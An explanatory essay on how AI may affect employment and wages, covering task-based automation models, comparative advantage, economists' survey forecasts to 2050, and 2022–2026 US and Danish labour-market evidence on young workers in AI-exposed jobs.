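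Physical work has a different barrier, which is the price of robots. According to Anthropic, robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. But they match or beat the cost of human labor for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. It could rise faster if AI makes robots much more versatile, because one machine could then do the work of several. For now, drivers and warehouse workers are far more exposed than nurses and general repair workers, whose tasks robots mostly can't do even in controlled surroundings.

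Some customers also want to deal with a person even when a machine could do the work. A patient, for example, may care a great deal whether a person delivers a diagnosis. Much of the work that neither robots nor language models can do is highly interpersonal, and the raters for Eloundou and colleagues had trouble rating tasks such as counselling, where people expect empathy. But meeting customers doesn't by itself make a job safe. Frey and Osborne rated cashiers as high risk because their work involves contact with people but little social skill, and many shoppers now use self-checkouts.

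## What happens to total employment and wages

Economists who agree that AI will be able to do most paid work can still disagree about how many people will have jobs and what those jobs will pay. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, distinguishes the views that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. AI could also do all three, and the outcome would then depend on the size of each effect.

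### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In papers from 2018 onwards, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the usual model for weighing these effects. They treat production as a collection of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do the ones that someone has found a way to automate. When machines take over a task, employers need fewer people for it. But production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more or spend what they save on other things, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. New technology also creates new tasks for people, such as maintaining the machines.

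The effect on pay follows from a simple identity:

average wage = labour's share of income × output ÷ number of workers

Suppose ten people produce $1,000,000 a year and receive 60% of it, or $60,000 each. Automation then cuts labour's share to 45%. If output doesn't change, the average wage falls to $45,000. If output rises by a third, the wage returns to $60,000, and any further growth raises it above that. A machine barely cheaper than a worker is therefore worse for wages than a much more productive one, because it displaces as many people but adds little output. The 0.7% productivity gain that Acemoglu expects from AI over ten years would not make up for a fall of even one percentage point in labour's share.

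Optimists rely heavily on new tasks to keep people employed. Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that these tasks are less new than they look. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people did before language models existed. If machines can do every small component of human work, they can also do new jobs as soon as those jobs appear. New tasks would then protect workers only while AI lacks some ability the tasks require.

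In the simplest version of the model, automation can lower wages but can't cause lasting unemployment, because wages fall until employers want to hire everyone willing to work. In practice, a minimum wage can stop pay from falling that far, and displaced workers need time to find other jobs. Some people will also decide that work no longer pays enough and stop looking, which lowers labour force participation without raising unemployment.

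### Comparative advantage

Herbert Simon used comparative advantage to argue that people would keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything. An example with two kinds of work shows what his argument does and doesn't guarantee.

| | Reports per hour | Care visits per hour | Reports given up for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI system is better at both, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to make one visit, while the person could write only half a report in the time they take to make one. As long as there aren't enough AI-hours to do everything, it makes sense for the person to do the visits. Each hour, the person makes two visits that would have taken the AI system 0.2 hours, which gives it time to write four more reports.

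The person's pay has a limit, however, because a client could buy the same two visits from the AI system:

highest wage = (2 ÷ 10) × cost of an AI-hour

The person can earn at most $10 an hour if an AI-hour costs $50, and at most $1 if it costs $5. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a person can do useful work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. A minimum wage of $7 would put the person out of work in the second case, since no client would pay $7 for visits that AI provides for $1.

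The fall in the hourly wage from $10 to $1 overstates the loss, though, because reports become cheaper too. An hour's wage buys four reports in both cases, at $2.50 each when an AI-hour costs $50 and at 25 cents each when it costs $5. Without AI, the person could have written only one report in that hour. The person is worse off only when buying things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as land. Rent of $1,000 a month takes 100 hours of work at $10 an hour but 1,000 hours at $1, and a month has only about 730 hours.

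Clients may also prefer a human visitor. If they value a person's visit twice as much as a machine's, the limit doubles to $20 or $2.

### The falling price of AI

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents.

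At that pace, the price of an AI-hour in the example would fall from $50 to $5 in about 11 months. But the estimate covers a fixed level of performance on test questions, so we can infer little from it about work that AI can't yet do. An employer who always needs the best model must keep moving to newer ones and won't get the full saving. The annual fall in price for a given level of performance also slows, from 75-fold at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Estimates also vary by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

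Any human supervision that AI needs also keeps wages up. Suppose supervising each AI visit costs $3. Two AI visits then cost $16 if an AI-hour costs $50, and $7 if it costs $5. The tenfold fall in the price of AI therefore cuts the person's highest possible wage by only a little over half. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

The price of an AI-hour also depends on how scarce computing power is. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A lasting shortage would keep AI-hours expensive and so raise the limit on wages.

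The shortage may not last. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate how many AI agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can produce through 2027. Running day and night, agents based on the best models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If AI companies sold even a fifth of this computing power at current prices, they would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. On the recent trend, the leading developers would earn only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows much faster than this trend, prices will fall or many chips will sit idle.

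### If machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh study what happens to wages as automation approaches 100% of tasks. They assume that tasks complement one another, so producing much more of one is of little use without more of the others. They represent this with a standard formula in which a number, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is 0.5 and overall productivity is set to 1, the formula simplifies to

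output = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ K + (1 − a)² ÷ L)

Here a is the share of tasks that machines can do, L is the number of workers, and K is the number of machines. Each machine can do as much as one worker on an automated task. The simplified formula holds until a reaches K ÷ (K + L). The table gives the results for one worker with four machines, and the wage for one worker with nine machines.

| Tasks automated | Output, 4 machines | Wage, 4 machines | Labour's share, 4 machines | Wage, 9 machines |
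|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% | 2.52 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% | 4.00 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% | 3.24 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise at first because machines produce plenty of whatever they can make, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later, too many people compete for too few human tasks, and wages fall to what a machine earns. With four machines per worker, wages fall to that level at 80% automation, even though people are still essential for a fifth of the tasks. With nine machines per worker, it happens at 90%. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and investment in more machines, which raises them. Once machines can do every task, adding machines no longer raises wages, because workers have no scarce tasks left.

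Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios. In the first, some tasks are always too complex for machines, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated in each period, and wages grow indefinitely at roughly the pace of the past century. In the second and third, AI can do every task within 20 years and within five years respectively, the range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Output grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse. In the fourth, a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages again collapse, but they recover once investment has caught up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these simulations, stresses that rapid automation can lower wages even if machines never learn to do everything.

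Wages do worse than in the basic model if the supply of minerals or other resources is fixed, while automating research raises all incomes, including wages. Society could also reserve some jobs for people even when machines can do them, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. The basic model ignores unequal ownership, which is an important omission. It has a single representative household that owns both the labour and the machines, so the household gets back any lost wages as income from capital, but most real families own few machines or shares.

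Restrepo reached a less gloomy conclusion about wages in a 2025 paper on an AGI economy, in which he distinguishes bottleneck work from other work. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth requires either an unlimited amount of it or an unlimited rise in the value of each extra unit. Generating electricity would presumably be a bottleneck, unlike performing stand-up comedy. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises the result, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work and total wages end up no lower than before AGI, but labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows. In the example above, if the wage stayed at 1 while output grew from 5 to 100, labour's share would fall from 20% to 1%.

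Restrepo's result and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh can both be right, depending on the starting point. In the table, full automation returns the wage to 1, its level before any automation, but someone who had been earning 2.56 would lose 61% of their pay. Total wages can also hold steady while many individuals lose. Restrepo's minimum rests on the intuition that people could always ignore AI and trade with one another as before. But they would need land and energy, and the owners of AI systems might outbid them for both.

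Critics of Restrepo's model think that people will remain more important than it implies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that growth will depend on human verification, since unchecked AI agents can produce work that only seems useful. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that even with unlimited computing power, people would keep a role if machines could not do some essential physical task at any finite cost. Both objections describe AI's present weaknesses well, but they hold in the long run only if AI remains worse than people at checking work or at some essential physical task.

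### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that human labour would go the way of horse labour. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of their work. After cars and tractors arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. Someone looking only at the record up to 1900 would have concluded that new technology was no threat to horses.

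Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. They could still pull carts, but once an engine did the same work for less than the cost of feed and stabling, the equivalent of a horse's wage, owners had no reason to keep the horse. Demand for transport kept growing, which also weakens the common argument that people will always have work because human wants are unlimited. Demand for a service can grow without raising demand for the labour that used to provide it.

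Brynjolfsson and McAfee think Leontief missed important differences between people and horses. People want some services from other people, such as teaching, therapy and live sport, and this could preserve jobs even if machines were technically better. People can also own capital, vote and revolt, which protects their income more than their employment. Alaska, for example, pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue ($1,884 each in 2014). A similar dividend from AI could support people who had no work, but people would have to vote for it, because the poorer half of the population typically owns little more than 5% of all wealth.

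Many labour economists expect workers to fare better than the horses did. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as high as in 2009–13 that lasts longer than it did then. He does expect large and often painful changes in which jobs exist and what they involve, including lower pay for some workers. He thinks these changes will take years and probably decades overall, though individual occupations may change quickly.

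Berger also asks who would buy the extra output if AI caused both rapid growth and mass unemployment, since people without jobs have little to spend. One possible answer is that the owners of AI companies would spend their profits on more chips, power plants and data centres. Investment in AI computing infrastructure had already doubled to 1.4% of US output by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Such investment could keep output growing for a long time without much more consumption by ordinary households, so weak consumer demand doesn't rule out fast growth alongside mass unemployment. But anyone who predicts both should explain who would buy what.

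### What economists forecast

The fullest evidence of what economists expect comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, then repeated their forecasts for each of three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030.

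| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Average probability, economists |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better than people at most mental and physical tasks; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

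An ability counts toward a scenario only if AI can match a person's cost and reliability, whether or not firms use it. Superforecasters put the probability of rapid progress at 12.6%, and the public put it at 18.1%. These probabilities may already be too low. By November 2026, METR's tests showed AI succeeding half the time at software tasks that take a person about a working week, so it seems to have passed the slow scenario four years early, at least in programming.

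Economists typically expected work to remain widespread even with rapid AI progress. They forecast that the labour force participation rate would fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050.

| Group | Participation in 2050, overall forecast | Participation in 2050, rapid progress | Annual economic growth by 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
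| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

The 55% is a median, and economists were very unsure of it. Karger and colleagues report an 80% interval of 45.5% to 61%. At the bottom of that range, about 45 million fewer people would be working or looking for work than if the current rate held. Economists also forecast mild unemployment with rapid progress, at 6% in both 2030 and 2050. AI experts expected 8% by 2050, still below Amodei's 10–20%.

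Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. They start from a participation rate of 62% in February 2026. It falls by 7 points with rapid progress and by 2.8 points, to 59.2%, with slow progress, so they treat the difference as the effect of AI:

(59.2% − 55.0%) × 270 million adults ≈ 11 million people

They round this down to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise. The figure counts only people who leave the labour force, not those who lose a job and look for another. It also assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects participation of about 62.2% in 2050. With that as the baseline, the loss would be about 19 million people. The CBO may be too optimistic about an ageing population, but the estimate depends heavily on the baseline used.

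Economists expected workers to do fairly well overall in the rapid scenario. They forecast that labour's share of output would fall to 45% by 2050, compared with 50% in their overall forecast, but that the economy would be about 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Labour income would then be about 13% higher, at $24.6 trillion instead of $21.9 trillion, and fewer people would share it. This calculation is rough because it combines separate medians, but it fits their forecast that the median household would earn $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, instead of about $93,000. In terms of the task model, they expected the productivity effect to outweigh displacement. They still expected inequality to rise, with the richest 10% of households owning 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

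### Disagreement about effects and about pace

To compare disagreement about AI's economic effects with disagreement about its pace, Karger and colleagues split the total variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

They then divided each part into individual economists' own uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

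| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the economy explains a larger share of the variance than disagreement about AI does. This contradicts an earlier analysis by Tom Cunningham, who concluded that the experts differ about AI and mostly agree about the economics. But most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from either kind of disagreement.

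The result is partly due to the mild forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress lowers participation by only 4.2 points more than slow progress does, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by about 0.6 points. If rapid progress lowered participation to 30%, the same increase in probability would change the forecast by about 4 points. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore can't matter much in a group that expects even very capable AI to change little, though it could matter a great deal among people who expect drastic effects.

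The scenarios are also broad, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may have very different systems in mind. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because respondents' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

### Why the forecasts are so mild

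The economists' most common explanation was that firms would need time to reorganise around AI, just as electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. This is a good reason to expect little change by 2030 but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adopt systems that already matched people on cost and reliability. Yet the economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% a year in the late 2020s to 3.5% in the late 2040s.

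They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, political instability, trade wars and an ageing population. The shortages could protect wages for a while by keeping AI-hours expensive, as the comparative-advantage example suggests. The other problems would mostly slow growth whether or not AI could do people's jobs, so they don't explain why AI would displace so few workers.

The survey may have encouraged cautious answers. The forecasting page displayed past data prominently, and Karger and colleagues say that respondents may have stuck too closely to it. Nearly all the median forecasts for the rapid scenario lie within the range of US history. Labor force participation, for example, was last below 60% in the 1960s, but that was because many women did not have paid jobs. A rate of 55% in 2050 would have a different cause, so the 1960s are little help in judging whether it is plausible.

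The people who answered may not represent the profession's leading experts on AI either. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Of the 69 economists who did, only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners, and 37% had published in a top economics journal. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on the survey and people who weren't.

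A more basic objection to mild forecasts is that past technologies left people with essential work and AI might not. If AI could also do the research that produces new technology, growth would no longer depend on the number of human researchers. Some economists therefore take much faster growth seriously. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, for example, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Others have discussed growth of around 30% a year. No group's median forecast in the survey came close to that, though some individual AI experts forecast more than 10%.

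The economists' forecasts for particular kinds of work support the critics' suspicion that they had not fully thought through the rapid scenario. In that scenario AI surpasses people at most mental tasks, yet the economists expected white-collar jobs to keep roughly their current 20% share of the labour force. Superforecasters expected 16% by 2050. The economists' views on which occupations would grow by 2030 also showed no relationship to the AI exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Some mismatch is reasonable, because jobs exposed to AI won't necessarily disappear and an ageing population will need more carers whatever AI can do. But the lack of any relationship suggests that most of the economists did not base their job forecasts on which tasks AI could do.

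Learning more about AI might not change respondents' economic forecasts much. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of LEAP, the monthly expert panel, in February 2026. The LEAP respondents thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts.

The economists can answer that forecasts of mass job loss have a poor record, and that their own forecasts aren't as complacent as they look. Their overall growth forecast of 2.5% a year to 2030 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. They also favour preparing for job losses, though mostly with modest measures. Most of them (72%) supported retraining, which the group expected to raise participation by about one percentage point in 2030 if progress is rapid. They estimated that a government job guarantee would raise participation more, but only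 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public.

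## What the labour market shows so far

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier. These figures show no sign of a move towards 10–20% unemployment, but national totals can hide large changes for particular groups.

### Fewer jobs and lower unemployment

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the job count comes from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, and the unemployment rate from a separate survey of about 60,000 households. A monthly change in the job count has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. The November fall is therefore too small to distinguish from no change, or even from the gain of 90,000 analysts expected.

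The unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, so it can fall without anyone finding a job. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the year. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force, which is everyone working or looking for work, shrank by 1 million. That means about 100,000 fewer people were working, so unemployment fell because the labour force shrank, not because more people found jobs. The comparison is rough because the Bureau updates its population estimates every January, which can change the totals even if nobody enters or leaves the labour force.

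A shrinking labour force also changes how many jobs the economy needs:

new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady = growth of the labour force × (1 − unemployment rate)

If the labour force grows by 100,000 people a month, employers must add 96,000 jobs a month to hold the unemployment rate at 4%. If the labour force shrinks by 1 million a year, or about 83,000 a month, they can cut 80,000 jobs a month without raising the rate.

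Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Newsweek that an ageing workforce and lower immigration explain why the country needs fewer new jobs. The October figures show little sign that AI has also discouraged people from looking for work. About 6 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, hardly changed over the month. Only 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available. Counting all 6 million as unemployed would have raised the October rate from 4.1% to about 7.4%.

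Economists disagree about whether the November report was good news. Demand for workers has probably weakened along with the supply. Hourly wages rose only 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, while prices rose 3.7%. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks employers have nearly run out of people to hire, but employers competing for scarce workers would normally raise pay faster.

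### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely quoted evidence that AI has affected employment concerns people aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to AI.

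Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Had employment in the exposed groups kept pace with the others, it would have grown by 10% too. It is about 19% below that level:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The first version of the study, published in August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13%, and a later version reported 16%. Comparing 13% with the new figure of 19% exaggerates how much the gap has grown, because the earlier figures were adjusted for events that affected a whole firm and the new one wasn't. On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

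A 19% shortfall also doesn't mean 19% of these jobs disappeared. If a graduate becomes a carer instead of a customer-service agent, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell only 1.9%. For workers of all ages, employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

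The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, so a general collapse in demand for those occupations is unlikely to be the cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Where the measure of handing tasks over was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Working with Claude was not associated with slower growth for this age group, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is a cause, since there is no obvious reason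 why higher interest rates would slow young workers' employment most in the occupations where people hand over the most tasks. But those occupations may share other features that explain the slower growth, such as being easy to move abroad.

The result depends heavily on whether the analysis controls for education. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018.

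| Characteristics of occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

With all three, the 95% range runs from about −19 to +3, so the gap could be zero. It isn't clear whether education belongs in the comparison. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, leaving education out attributes the effect of their poorer schooling to AI. If AI replaces knowledge people learn at college, including education removes part of AI's real effect. Occupations with few graduates offer some evidence that AI is a cause, since young people's employment also fell in the most exposed of them and grew in the least exposed.

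ADP's clients are not typical of the economy either, since they include too many large firms and manufacturers. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a range from −5.5 to +1.1. At the ADP firms it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey. It also reports that estimates that allow for firm-wide events, as the original 13% did, now vary more with the choice of method, and it does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

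Graduates' own records are consistent with this. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking work in lower-paying sectors, which may explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. For example, an employer can pay new software developers as much as before while graduates who couldn't get developer jobs earn less working in shops.

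Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when many new graduates are looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

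These findings are compatible if many graduates shut out of exposed occupations took other work. Someone who planned to be an analyst and now waits tables counts as employed in unemployment statistics. The household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

### Denmark and the use of AI by firms

An exposure rating describes what AI could do in an occupation, so none of these comparisons shows whether the firms that hired fewer people were using AI. Danish records allow a more direct test, and they are also the best evidence from outside the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of who uses chatbots to official records of pay and hours. They compared the change over time among adopters with the change among everyone else:

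effect = change for adopters − change for non-adopters

Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive. But the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The result held for heavy users and for early-career jobs. Workers did change occupations and take on new AI-related tasks.

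Karger and colleagues, summarising the two economists' 2025 work, report that early-career employment fell in Denmark much as it did in the United States, but that the fall was not strongly linked to whether a firm used generative AI. If young people's employment fell by 10% both at firms that used AI and at firms that didn't, for example, the formula would give an effect of zero, and a cause common to all firms would be more likely. The Danish finding is the strongest evidence against attributing the American figures to AI.

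This evidence doesn't settle whether AI is reducing employment. Firms that haven't adopted AI may stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it soon, and their staff may use chatbots without telling anyone. Firms that adopt AI early may also have been growing anyway, which would hide job losses. Denmark may differ from the United States, and two years of data on chatbots are weak evidence of how the AI agents of late 2026, which can finish much longer tasks, will affect jobs.

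### Pay in exposed work

If employers need fewer workers in a field, both employment and wages there should eventually fall. A 2026 paper by Davis, which Karger and colleagues also summarise, found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages had not fallen.

Average wages can hold steady even when demand for workers falls, because employers rarely cut pay and the mix of staff changes. Suppose a firm has five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises from $75,000 to $81,250 even though nobody got a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by following people who stayed at the same firm. Base pay for these workers grew somewhat more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, but this was true of older workers as well as young ones, and the difference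 was much smaller than the gap in employment.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the asset manager Apollo, reached the opposite result from Davis. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of actual Claude use, and found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where exposure was high. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest earners, and was not significant among top earners. This pattern is odd if AI is the cause, because better-paid occupations are generally more exposed. Something else that affected low-paid workers after 2023 may be responsible.

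### The white-collar workforce as a whole

Studies of the whole workforce have found less evidence that AI is affecting jobs than studies of young workers have. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. Its first analysis covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found the labour market mostly stable, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the occupations most at risk should have shrunk. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

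This doesn't contradict the findings about young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those workers amounts to only about 1% of total employment:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1%

A change that small would be hard to see in the national mix of occupations, which shifts every year for many reasons. The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement by October 2026, but it can't rule out serious harm to one age group.

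*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives a larger number, based on a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The researchers say that employers never hired workers for the missing jobs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

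The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If the trend line starts from the actual level in 2019, white-collar employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend. Slower growth in the labour force, rather than AI, could account for much of that gap. The report's other figure, which doesn't depend on a trend line, is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

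That fall may not be continuing everywhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that professional and business services, a sector with many office jobs, gained 70,000 jobs in October 2026 and 269,000 since a low point a year earlier. The sector also includes temporary staff, cleaners and security guards, so the recovery isn't purely in office work.

Goldman Sachs puts AI's current effect much lower. In late May it estimated that AI was eliminating a net 11,000 or so US jobs a month, down from 16,000 two months earlier, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate AI would remove 132,000 jobs in a year, less than 0.1% of the labour force. Nobody can check the estimate against the official job count, because a monthly change in that count must reach 122,000 to be statistically significant.

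### Rival explanations

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak November report to interest rates and inflation. Rates probably help explain slow hiring overall, but they explain the gap among young workers poorly. Occupations sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which fell mostly on goods-producing industries.

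**Pandemic over-hiring can explain only part of the decline.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when many office workers could work from home. At the ADP firms with records since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, leaving 17 that the boom can't explain. The reversal was complete by November 2022, when a simple return to normal should have ended. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computing jobs, where over-hiring was most notorious.

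Ageing and immigration best explain why unemployment is low despite few new jobs. They do much less to explain why employers hire fewer 23-year-olds for work exposed to AI than for other work. Retirements should, if anything, create openings for young workers.

Remote work may explain the link between AI and hiring, because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with, and managers may find it harder to train beginners who work from home. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link weakened greatly when they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to payroll records and still found a link. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher graduate unemployment in 2026 where remote work was common, so remote work remains a serious rival explanation.

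**A general hiring slowdown.** A hiring slowdown hurts people who don't yet have a job more than those who do, whatever its cause. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) compares five possible influences on young workers' prospects between April 2023 and December 2025, including immigration and manufacturing employment. Fewer job openings overall explained the largest share of the decline. AI-related openings, presumably a proxy for firms' investment in AI, also explained a meaningful share, especially among new graduates. These effects may overlap, since AI may be one reason overall openings fell.

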